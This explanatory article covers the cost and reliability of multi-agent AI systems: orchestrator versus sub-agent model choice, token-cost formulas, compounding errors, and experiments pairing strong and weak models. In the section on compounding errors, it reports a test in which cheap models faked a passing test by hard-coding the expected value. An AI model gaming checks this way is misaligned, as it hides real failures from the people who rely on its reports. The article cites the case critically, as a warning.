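# When a fast or older AI model is enough to direct a team of specialised agents

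## How a central model works with specialised sub-agents

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, open files or run code, and that keeps working until the task is done. For longer jobs, developers now combine several agents. A central model, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into parts, assigns them to sub-agents, judges what they return and writes the final result. Each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools. The roles can run on different models, and the most expensive models cost about a hundred times as much as the cheapest for the same amount of text. Developers therefore have to decide which roles need an expensive model, and whether the orchestrator is one of them.

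### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a purchasing manager uploads a draft contract with a payroll supplier and asks whether it meets the current rules on staff data. The central model first plans what it needs, which is the current rules, the contract clauses they affect, and the company's purchasing policy. These are in different places, so it assigns each to a different sub-agent. Developers write a short description of each sub-agent in advance, and the central model matches tasks to those descriptions, according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Subagents in the SDK*.

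Next the orchestrator writes a brief for each part. The searcher's brief might ask for the rules now in force in Germany on passing payroll data to an outside company, with the name, effective date and an official source for each, in ten lines at most. The policy reader can start at the same time as the searcher, but the contract reader has to wait because it needs the list of rules to pick out the relevant clauses. In *Multiagent*, Nowicki (2026) built a working example with a similar structure for a fictional company that writes sales proposals. Its coordinator starts a web researcher and a pricing agent together. Once the researcher has reported, it starts the agent that picks case studies, and then it writes a two-page proposal from the three reports.

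The searcher meanwhile runs a query, opens some pages, discards most of them and searches again. After perhaps thirty pages, it writes its ten-line report. The orchestrator reads the three reports, compares clauses with rules, and either writes the answer or asks for more. According to *Multiagent orchestration*, Anthropic's hosted service keeps a sub-agent available after it reports, with its earlier work intact, so the orchestrator can ask it follow-up questions.

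A single contract may not need a team. Anthropic's sample contract reviewer is instructed to read one or two contracts itself and to start a parallel run only for more than a few. For larger batches, Anthropic suggests having a second agent check every contract for anything the first one missed, and listing any contracts that no agent could read. The sample also turns web search off because reviewing contracts doesn't use the web. The purchasing manager's request needs web search because the answer depends on current rules.

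### Tokens, tools and the harness

Models process text in tokens, which are fragments that average about three-quarters of a word in English. Model makers charge per million tokens, and they charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. A model's context is everything it reads at one step, including instructions, history and tool results.

The model cannot open a web page itself. To get one, the searcher writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the input, such as a search query. Other software, called the harness, runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness as the scaffolding around a model, including the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. In a team, the harness also starts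 the sub-agents and carries their reports back.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the harness has to resend the whole history, along with the newest results and the tool descriptions. This is one reason cost rises with the number of steps. Model makers reduce this cost by caching the processed form of text the model has already read, and Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal input price, or less, to reuse it. The cache works for only one model, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model partway through loses the discount on everything so far. Anthropic advises developers who want a cheaper model to keep the main one in place and run the cheaper one as a sub-agent.

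OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results. One search therefore costs a cent, the same as 100,000 input tokens on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, or 1,000 on GPT-6 Astra. For a search agent running on a fast-tier model (a cheaper, quicker and less capable model sold alongside the best ones), the search fees can easily exceed the cost of reading the results.

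### What crosses between orchestrator and sub-agent

A sub-agent normally starts with an almost empty context. In Anthropic's system, it receives its standing instructions, the brief, its tool definitions and any project instruction file, but not the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the orchestrator's tool results. If the manager mentioned earlier that the supplier stores its data in India, and the orchestrator left that out of the brief, the searcher will probably return the rules for storage inside the EU. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far.

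The information returned is just as limited, since the central model receives only the sub-agent's final message. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, explains that logs and exploratory notes bury useful information in the main conversation, and that a model's performance degrades as less relevant material builds up. Separating the agents also limits what can leak from one job into another. Nowicki argues for a separate pricing agent on the grounds that an agent confined to the company's pricing rules cannot bring in a competitor's price from the web.

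Because the orchestrator receives only a ten-line report from the searcher, it judges the work without the evidence behind it. If the searcher mistakes a repealed rule for a current one, the report looks the same as it would if the searcher were right. The orchestrator might still catch the error by asking for dates and sources and opening one of the sources, or by noticing that the report conflicts with its training data. Both checks require a capable model, and the second also requires fairly recent training.

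Some systems rely even less on the final check. In what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, the central model writes a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results between them without sending every result through the central model's context. The central model then influences the outcome mostly through the plan it wrote at the start.

### Three meanings of "less up to date"

People may call a model out of date because it is an older release, because its training data stops earlier, or because it is the small model in the range and they mistake its weakness for age. These reasons are largely unrelated, as current prices show.

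An older model can cost more than a newer one. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and now labels it "legacy". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 and $40. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, at a promotional rate, and $2 for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. A company may have good reasons to keep an old model in the central role, such as prompts it has already tested, but it shouldn't assume that this saves money.

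A top-tier model can have an earlier training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, than a small model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 and prices of $10 and $50. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, has a cutoff of June 2026. A rule published in May could therefore be in the cheaper model's training data but not in the more expensive model's.

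Haiku 5.5 is also an example of a smaller, faster tier. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists its starting prices as $0.10 and $0.50 and recommends it for high-volume work such as classification, extraction and routing. It has the same cutoff as Opus 5.5, which costs forty times Haiku's starting price.

| Model | Place in the range | Input / output, per million tokens | Training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
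| GPT-6 Astra | Top tier | $10 / $50 | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Top tier, older release | $10 / $50 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Top tier | $8 / $40 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Upper tier | $4 / $20 | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Middle tier | $2 / $10 | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Middle tier, older release | $2 / $10 | January 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Fast tier | from $0.10 / $0.50 | June 2026 |

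A model's speed is a weaker indicator of its capability than the tier names suggest. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, so developers can get a faster orchestrator without switching to a weaker model. Makers also let developers set a model's effort, meaning how much it deliberates and checks before it answers. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on a coding test for a third of the cost. A stronger model at low effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort, so price per token alone does not determine which orchestrator is cheaper.

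Prices change quickly, especially for the cheapest models. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, but left the price of that generation's top model unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By late September, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50.

### Ways to combine a strong model with a cheap one

Developers combine stronger and weaker models in several ways, and people confuse their names. The methods differ in who splits the task and how much the stronger model is given to read.

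| Arrangement | Who splits the task | What the stronger model reads | Who writes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong orchestrator, cheap sub-agents | The stronger model | The request and the sub-agents' short reports | The stronger model |
| Cheap orchestrator, strong sub-agents | The cheaper model | A brief from the cheaper model | The cheaper model |
| Advisor arrangement | Nobody | The cheaper model's whole transcript | The cheaper model |
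| Routing | Nobody | The whole request, if the router picks the stronger model | The model the router picked |
| Cascade | Nobody | The whole request, if the cheap model's answer looks poor | The last model to try |

Most of Anthropic's own examples pair a strong orchestrator with cheap sub-agents. In one, Opus 5.5 is the engineering lead, and a code reviewer and a test writer run on Haiku 5.5. A weaker orchestrator can direct stronger sub-agents without any special feature, because a developer can give each predefined sub-agent its own model. Anthropic's guide for programmers includes a security reviewer that runs on the stronger Opus for strict reviews and on Sonnet otherwise, whatever model called it. OpenAI's test version of multi-agent work for programmers doesn't allow this mix, because sub-agents share the model of the agent that started them.

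In the advisor arrangement, the cheaper model does the work and calls a stronger one for guidance at moments it chooses. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual pattern, in which a large orchestrator directs small workers. It resembles a cheap orchestrator with one strong sub-agent, but the stronger model gets its information differently. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* specifies that the request for advice contains no text from the cheaper model. Instead, the server sends the full transcript to the advisor, which has no tools and typically returns 400 to 700 tokens of advice. The cheaper model therefore has to recognise when it needs help but doesn't have to explain the problem, whereas an orchestrator that calls a strong sub-agent has to do both. Anthropic sells both the advisor arrangement and the usual pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for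 Fable 5's high cost* describes Sonnet 5 working with Fable 5 as its advisor, and Fable 5 planning for a group of Sonnet 5 workers.

Routing and cascades involve no delegation. A router estimates how hard the manager's question is and sends all of it to one model. A cascade sends the question to a cheap model first, then to a more expensive one if the answer fails some check.

Researchers began using delegation and cascades with language models in 2023. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song, Tan and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT split a request into tasks, choose a specialised model for each from the Hugging Face library by its description, and summarise the results. Many of those models handled images or sound, which ChatGPT could not process at the time, so it was directing models that were better than it at those tasks. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a cascade, which queried models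 in sequence until a small scoring model rated an answer reliable. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested having Sonnet 4.5 plan the work and direct a team of Haiku 4.5s. Its coding agent, Claude Code, gained teams with a lead agent in February 2026 (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). OpenAI released sub-agents for Codex to all users in March, and Willison, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found them very similar to Claude Code's. Both companies now offer delegation to businesses that build their own agents, Anthropic through the service described in its *New in Claude Managed Agents* and OpenAI through its Agents API.

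Whether a fast or older model is enough for the central role matters most when a cheap orchestrator directs strong sub-agents. The weaker model then writes the plan and the briefs, and makes the final decision on work it might not have been able to do itself. Model makers mostly recommend the opposite, a strong orchestrator with cheaper sub-agents. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its "strongest lead agent" and says it can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, even more than a thousand, while it markets Haiku 5.5 for narrow, repetitive jobs. Anthropic earns money from both models, so its advice needs checking against measurements. But the advice also makes economic sense, because an orchestrator that reads only short reports uses few of the team's tokens, so using a cheaper model for that role may save very little.

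## What calculation predicts about cost and error

The best-known argument for using cheaper models inside agents is about model size, not speed or training date. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) claim that small models are powerful enough for most of an agent's calls, suit those calls better than large models do, and cost less. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their position paper relies on other researchers' benchmarks and their own estimates.

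### The case for small models

The cited evidence for the capability of small models is that some match much larger ones. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and writing code while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. These skills are useful for a sub-agent, but none of the cited benchmarks tests whether a model can split up a task or judge another model's report.

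The paper argues that small models suit agents because an agent uses only a narrow part of what a language model can do. The surrounding software expects replies in one exact format, and a developer can train a small model on that format in a few GPU-hours. The training takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which come from the agent's own logs. This works well for a sub-agent that extracts the same clauses from contracts every day, but less well for an orchestrator, which gets a different request each time.

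"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. The paper also accepts as valid the objection that a company running its own small model has to pay for servers and staff and may struggle to keep the servers busy, and it considers the question open. The objection matters less for a company that rents a fast-tier model, since Anthropic runs the servers and Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5.

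The most common objection to the paper's position is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can design small models differently, train them for the task, and let them reason for longer at low cost. They add that agents break problems into subtasks so simple that general understanding hardly matters. The second reply assumes that something has already broken the problem up correctly, which is the orchestrator's job. In the paper's example of a mixed system, a large model directs a small one. Belcak and colleagues would use small models throughout only where ordinary program code directs the work. They also concede that large models may stay dominant simply because the industry has already invested in them.

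The paper estimates how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agents:

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Work that still favours a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | Architecture, adaptive planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | Multi-step reasoning, following a long conversation |
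| Cradle | Operates desktop programs | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

These figures come from considering what each agent uses a model for, and the paper reports no runs with the small models in place. Much of the work in the last column is the kind an orchestrator does. NVIDIA's project page likewise recommends small models for routine tasks and large ones for complex reasoning.

The authors promised to publish the critiques they received. So far NVIDIA's correspondence page has one letter, from Alexei Novikov in July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. Novikov liked the paper but thought it should answer people who expect reasoning models to replace agent workflows. He also wrote that many financial institutions cannot send confidential data to an outside model, which is a reason to run a small one themselves. Belcak replied that small models can reason too. Neither discussed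 which model should direct the work.

### What a loop of calls costs

The price of one call says little about the price of a task, because the harness resends the history at every step. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, a test of business software from the company Writer, give a formula for this. Suppose an agent takes k steps, the instructions and tool descriptions come to S tokens, and each step adds m tokens to the history. The harness sends the fixed text k times. It resends the first step's addition k − 1 times, the second step's k − 2 times, and so on. The total input is therefore:

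kS + mk(k − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. For illustration, take 10,000 tokens of fixed text and 2,000 new tokens per step:

| Steps | Fixed text, in tokens | Resent history, in tokens | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 190,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 380,000 | 580,000 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 1,560,000 | 1,960,000 |

Four times as many steps take about ten times as much input. Caching makes the input cheaper, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps. If 90% of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the list price, the average input token costs 19% of the list price.

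To slow that growth, the harness has to compact the history by replacing older steps with a summary. Ali and colleagues calculate that this makes growth nearly linear. But compaction can raise the cost if the agent goes looking for what the summary left out. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, found that compaction raised GPT-5.5's cost from $0.34 to $2.67 per task because the model kept rechecking things. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%.

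*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of these effects in practice by running eight models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2, four times each on 500 software repairs. An average repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. For Sonnet 4.5, which the paper examined more closely, rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase. All eight models are now old, but their harness sent the full history again at each step, as the formula assumes.

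The same arithmetic shows how much a cheaper orchestrator can save. Suppose four sub-agents take ten steps each to do the 40-step job, and the orchestrator takes five. With the same token figures, the sub-agents read 760,000 tokens and the orchestrator reads 70,000. Together that is less than half of what a single agent would read. At the list prices of Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and ignoring caching and output, the input costs are:

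| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Input cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | $3.32 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | $3.05 |
| Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | $0.36 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | $0.08 |

Using a cheap model only for the orchestrator saves just 8%, while using one only for the sub-agents saves 89%. Once the sub-agents are cheap, the orchestrator accounts for most of the remaining cost, but switching it to a cheap model too saves only another 27 cents. These figures assume that Haiku would need no more steps than Opus and would give the sub-agents no extra tasks.

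### Why a cheaper model can cost more per completed task

That assumption matters because cost grows with the square of the number of steps when re-sent history makes up most of the bill. A model at half the price then loses its advantage once it needs about 1.4 times as many steps (the square root of 2). A model at a fortieth of the price can take about six times as many steps before it loses its advantage.

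In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of extra steps by running the same model at different reasoning settings. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, against 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off saved tokens within each call, but tasks cost 4.58 times as much because the extra calls raised input costs twelvefold.

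Models also vary in how much they read. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per repair than GPT-5, and the gap remained on tasks that every model solved. The most wasteful models repeated about half of their file actions and were slow to stop when a repair was failing. On repairs that no model solved, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Cost per completed task reflects this waste because it divides all spending, including spending on failed attempts, by the number of tasks finished correctly.

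Hidden reasoning can have the same effect within a single call. In the first version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more across nine benchmarks. List price is still a reasonable first guess at which model will cost less, since it was right in nearly four out of five comparisons.

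Zettl and Gosmar (2026) tested a forecast of this kind on current models in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*. They compared one call to Opus 5.5 with a fixed sequence of planner, coder and reviewer on 135 programming tasks. When Opus filled all three roles, the team wrote 2.95 times as much text as the single call. Counting output alone, Haiku's lower prices could make the team cheaper than the single call only if Haiku wrote at least 68% of the text. Haiku wrote 74% when it was planner and reviewer. A forecast that also counted input predicted that this team would cost almost the same as the single call, but it cost 27% more because Haiku reasoned at greater length than Opus had in those roles.

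The results were worst on the harder tasks, which asked for a whole class (a group of related functions that share data):

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One call to Opus 5.5 | 90.2% | $0.0287 |
| One call to Haiku 5.5 | 52.5% | $0.0020 |
| Opus 5.5 in all three roles | 87.8% | $0.0898 |
| Haiku 5.5 plans and reviews, Opus 5.5 codes | 77.3% | $0.0429 |

The planner in this experiment didn't choose its sub-agents or search for anything, so it did only part of an orchestrator's job. The reviewer also wrote the final code, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from Haiku's plans and how much from its reviews. But the experiment shows that a developer has to measure token use with the intended model in each role, and cannot infer it from a team of strong models.

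### How errors add up along a chain

If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p to the power n. At p = 0.95, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Small increases in p allow much longer tasks. The chance of success is about even at 13 steps when p is 0.95, at 69 when it is 0.99, and at almost 700 when it is 0.999. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this calculation to argue for cutting a task into the smallest possible steps, so that an agent can focus on one at a time.

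An orchestrator that checks each report can raise the success rate. Suppose it catches 80% of errors and allows one retry, which succeeds 95% of the time. A step then succeeds if the first attempt was right (0.95), or if it was wrong, the orchestrator caught the error, and the retry worked (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.038). The success rate is then 0.988 per step and about 0.89 over ten steps. If the orchestrator catches only 40% of errors, the ten-step rate falls to 0.73. In this example, the quality of the checking makes as much difference as a large change in the sub-agents.

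The calculation assumes that the orchestrator never rejects good work. If it does so with probability f and catches real errors with probability c, each step succeeds with probability:

p + p(1 − p)(c − f)

For reliability, only the difference between c and f matters, where c is the share of bad work the orchestrator rejects and f is the share of good work it rejects. If the two are equal, checking adds the cost of retries without improving reliability, however strict the orchestrator is. With c at 0.8, raising f from 0 to 0.2 lowers the ten-step chain's chance of success from 0.89 to 0.80 and raises the share of steps that sub-agents redo from 4% to 23%.

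A retry can also fail for the same reason as the first attempt, for instance if the brief omits a fact the searcher needs, as in the payroll example. If retries succeed only half the time, the chain's chance of success drops from 0.89 to 0.74. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) object to measures that divide cost by accuracy because asking a model the same question again does not reliably produce a right answer.

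The orchestrator may also make the same mistake as the agent it checks. If both treat a repealed rule as still in force, the orchestrator will accept the agent's report. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, describes an extreme case from his own setup. He gave cheap local models a task where the correct result was a failing test, and in 10 of 13 configurations the agent faked a pass by writing the expected value into the code. This was one engineer's test of one model family, but it shows why a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes or has better evidence. Having a stronger model reread everything can also use up the saving, a problem Mane calls the "verification tax".

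Some errors never trigger a check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs. In most of them, evidence against the error was already in the record, but no agent acted on it. A wrong plan is even harder to catch by checking individual steps, because each step can be correct and still answer the wrong question. If the plan is right 90% of the time, the chain with the good checker succeeds about 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.89).

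Assuming that steps fail independently can also make the forecast too low. Suppose every step succeeds on half of all tasks, while steps on the other half succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but 67% of ten-step chains now succeed instead of 60%, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software. Models completed 61% of the 20-subtask chains, or 74% excluding chains that no model ever passed. The 74% figure is 33 percentage points higher than the rate predicted by multiplying the subtask success rates. Part of the gap probably comes from the benchmark's design, since few subtasks depended on earlier ones and efficient runs needed fewer than 20 calls.

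*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, warns that long runs may fail faster than a constant error rate predicts when agents cannot notice and undo an early mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption and finds that runs tend to end either well or very badly. The constant-error formula is therefore better for comparing designs than for forecasting how often one will succeed.

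### When the saving is worth the extra failures

A cheaper system is worth using if the money it saves per task exceeds its extra failure rate multiplied by the loss per failure. Suppose a cheap system costs $0.12 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a strong one costs $0.60 and succeeds 90% of the time. The cheap system saves $0.48 per task but fails 10 percentage points more often, so it is worth using only if a failure costs less than $4.80 ($0.48 ÷ 0.10). Ten minutes of work by an employee who costs $30 an hour costs $5, which is more than that.

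Cost per completed task makes the cheap system look better, at $0.15 against $0.67 for the strong one, because it counts the money spent on failed attempts but not the damage they do. It is a good basis for choosing a model only when failures are obvious and harmless.

The break-even rule also applies to Zettl and Gosmar's harder tasks. In the three-role team, using Haiku as planner and reviewer saved about 4.6 cents per task and lowered the success rate by about 10.5 points. The saving is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about 43 cents. Replacing the single Opus call with a single Haiku call saved 2.5 cents and lowered the success rate by almost 38 points, so the break-even failure cost is about 7 cents. Few businesses have tasks where a wrong result costs so little, unless software can catch the error automatically.

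Zellinger and Thomson call the loss per failure the "price of error". For medical diagnosis, they estimate it at $333 by multiplying a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one. The real loss is higher, because the estimate leaves out harm to patients who never sue. On hard maths questions, they found that a strong model usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents, if speed didn't matter. They conclude that businesses should normally use the most powerful model available. That advice fits tasks like theirs, where a query costs a few cents. It is less clearly right for long agent runs, where *Same Context, Different Agents* recorded an average of $8.46 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 for a GLM model.

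The loss from a failure also depends on whether anyone notices it. Suppose a failure costs $2 if the orchestrator reports it and $50 if a wrong answer reaches a customer. If the orchestrator reports 90% of failures, the average loss per failure is $6.80. If it reports 60%, the average is $21.20. A weak orchestrator can therefore lose money both by failing more often and by reporting more of its failures as successes.

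Calculation cannot supply the real value of p for a given team, which depends partly on the orchestrator's briefs. A sub-agent's score on a benchmark with clearly written questions may therefore be too optimistic. Nor can calculation show how well a weak orchestrator checks answers, which general ability does not reliably predict. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on its own, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was the better first model in a cascade because it was better at recognising its own wrong answers. In Zettl and Gosmar's study, Haiku 5.5 also had to decide which tasks to keep and which to pass to Opus. It failed 28.8% of the tasks it kept, and it could solve 48.6% of the tasks it passed on every time it tried them.

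## Experiments that vary the strength of orchestrator and sub-agents separately

In the worked example above, a cheap orchestrator saves little money, but the calculation cannot measure how much worse its results would be. To find out, researchers change the orchestrator's model while keeping the sub-agents fixed, or do the reverse. Few have tested a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents, the arrangement most relevant here.

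### Changing only the orchestrator

Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, built a team that operates desktop programs and websites by looking at the screen and clicking. The orchestrator draws up a plan of linked subtasks, starts up to four sub-agents at once, and changes the plan as they report. In one experiment, every sub-agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that solved a quarter of the 36 desktop tasks by itself. Only the orchestrator changed:

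| Orchestrator | Tasks solved | Orchestrator's cost per task | Orchestrator's cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.3% | $0.46 | $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | $0.28 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | $0.42 | $0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | $0.24 | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.1% | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.3% | $0.37 | $1.11 |
| None (one Qwen agent) | 25.0% | – | – |

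Every orchestrator increased the number of tasks solved, so none was below the capability floor, the level below which delegation mostly fails. But the two fast-tier models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, added only three or four, while Opus added twelve. Sonnet, a middle-tier model, came within two tasks of Opus for about 60% of the cost. With only 36 tasks, small differences like that one could be due to chance.

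GPT-5.4 mini, another cheap model that lost its price advantage, cost more per completed task than Opus. Flash-Lite cost almost nothing, saving 45 cents per task compared with Opus, but it failed 22 percentage points more often. By the break-even rule, it is the better choice only if a failure costs less than about $2.

Most of Opus's contribution came from revising its first plan. When Koh and colleagues allowed no revisions, the team solved 27.8% of the tasks, barely more than the single agent. The team solved 47.2% when Opus could revise the plan up to five times, and 58.3% when it could do so up to ten times. An orchestrator that writes a sensible plan but cannot tell from a report that the plan has gone wrong would have missed nearly all of that benefit.

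The gap between orchestrators was smaller on four full-sized tests, where the sub-agents ran on the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared Opus with a second copy of that 27B model in the central role:

| Test | One 27B agent | 27B model directs 27B sub-agents | Opus 4.6 directs 27B sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web (short web tasks) | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
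| WebTailBench (mixed web tasks) | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% |
| Odysseys (long web tasks) | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The 27B orchestrator achieved over 90% of Opus's improvement on Odysseys, where tasks such as planning a trip split naturally into separate searches, but about a third on WebTailBench. It was faster than Opus on two of the four tests and slower on the other two.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison on harder work. Agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The sub-agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three models. Upgrading the orchestrator from Luna to the middle model, Terra, raised the score by 20.9%, and moving from Terra to the largest, Sol, added a further 15.4%. Terra directing a team of Lunas still scored 10.3% below Sol working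 alone, so on this kind of task small sub-agents did not make up for a moderately capable orchestrator.

One simulation suggests that stronger orchestrators are better at planning how information passes between agents. *OrchBench* (2026) compared plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro with plans by a weaker model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. The simulator lowers a plan's score if the plan omits a hand-over of results that another agent needs, or if it makes an agent compress too much text. Without those two penalties, the planners scored almost the same. The weaker model had apparently split the tasks well enough but planned the hand-overs badly. A harness could add some of the missing hand-overs automatically. However, the simulation used only valid plans and no real sub-agents.

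### Changing both roles

Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026), in *OptAgent*, tested all 25 pairings of five models as orchestrator and sub-agents. Their system helps to run buildings. For example, a manager might ask it how costs and comfort would change with a more efficient cooling system and a larger battery. The orchestrator divides the request among 11 specialist sub-agents, which have 72 tools for changing settings, running simulations and comparing results. They tested each pairing on 53 requests with three ways of planning, for a total of 3,975 runs.

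The orchestrator's model affected accuracy much more than the specialists' model did. With the strongest orchestrator, accuracy stayed high whichever model the specialists used, and exceeded 90% even with the least successful planning method. Stronger specialists helped little under a weak orchestrator, because it gave them the wrong subtasks or put the steps in the wrong order. Half the runs scored above 70% and nearly all the rest scored below 30%, which fits the idea that one early planning mistake ruins every later step.

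The scoring probably exaggerates the orchestrator's importance. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the system used the expected agents, tools, steps and settings, and did not grade the final answer. In two of the three planning methods, the orchestrator also chose the tools and filled in the settings, leaving the specialists little to decide.

The strongest orchestrator in this study was GPT-4o mini, a fast-tier model from 2024 that cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Although it is now old and weak, it was accurate enough to direct routine work with known tools and a predictable order of steps. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the orchestrator's ability mattered most, but that a modest level was enough for this kind of work.

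Better planning instructions also helped the weaker orchestrators. When an orchestrator had to read the full description of every tool before planning, the system chose the right tools 22% of the time on average. When it first picked tools by name and then read only the descriptions of those tools, the average rose to 69%. GPT-4o mini already did well with the first method, so most of the improvement must have come from the other four models.

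Model size did not reliably predict performance. A 4-billion-parameter model had complete failures more often than a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model simply followed instructions, while the larger one tried to plan but wasn't good enough at it.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that the orchestrator matters most, this time by grading final answers. Their orchestrator directed a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, all running on Qwen3 models. The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching, reading files and calculating. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that could reason before acting scored 23.0% with either 1.7B or 8B sub-agents and 23.6% with 32B sub-agents, a difference of one question.

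Without reasoning, the same orchestrator scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. In one case, it was asked about a line of dialogue in an online video. It called a video-analysis tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. With reasoning turned on, it identified that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search.

These results are better evidence for letting a small orchestrator reason than for choosing a larger one, which is a narrower claim than the paper makes. Reasoning in the orchestrator helped a great deal, but making the orchestrator larger did not. When every agent could reason and the sub-agents had 8 billion parameters, an 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and a 32B orchestrator scored 21.2%.

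The comparison with single agents also needs care:

| Setup, with reasoning on | GAIA score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One 8B model without tools | 8.5% | 4.1 |
| One 8B agent with tools | 21.8% | 52.8 |
| One 32B agent with tools | 23.0% | 90.1 |
| 8B orchestrator with 8B sub-agents | 23.0% | 14.9 |

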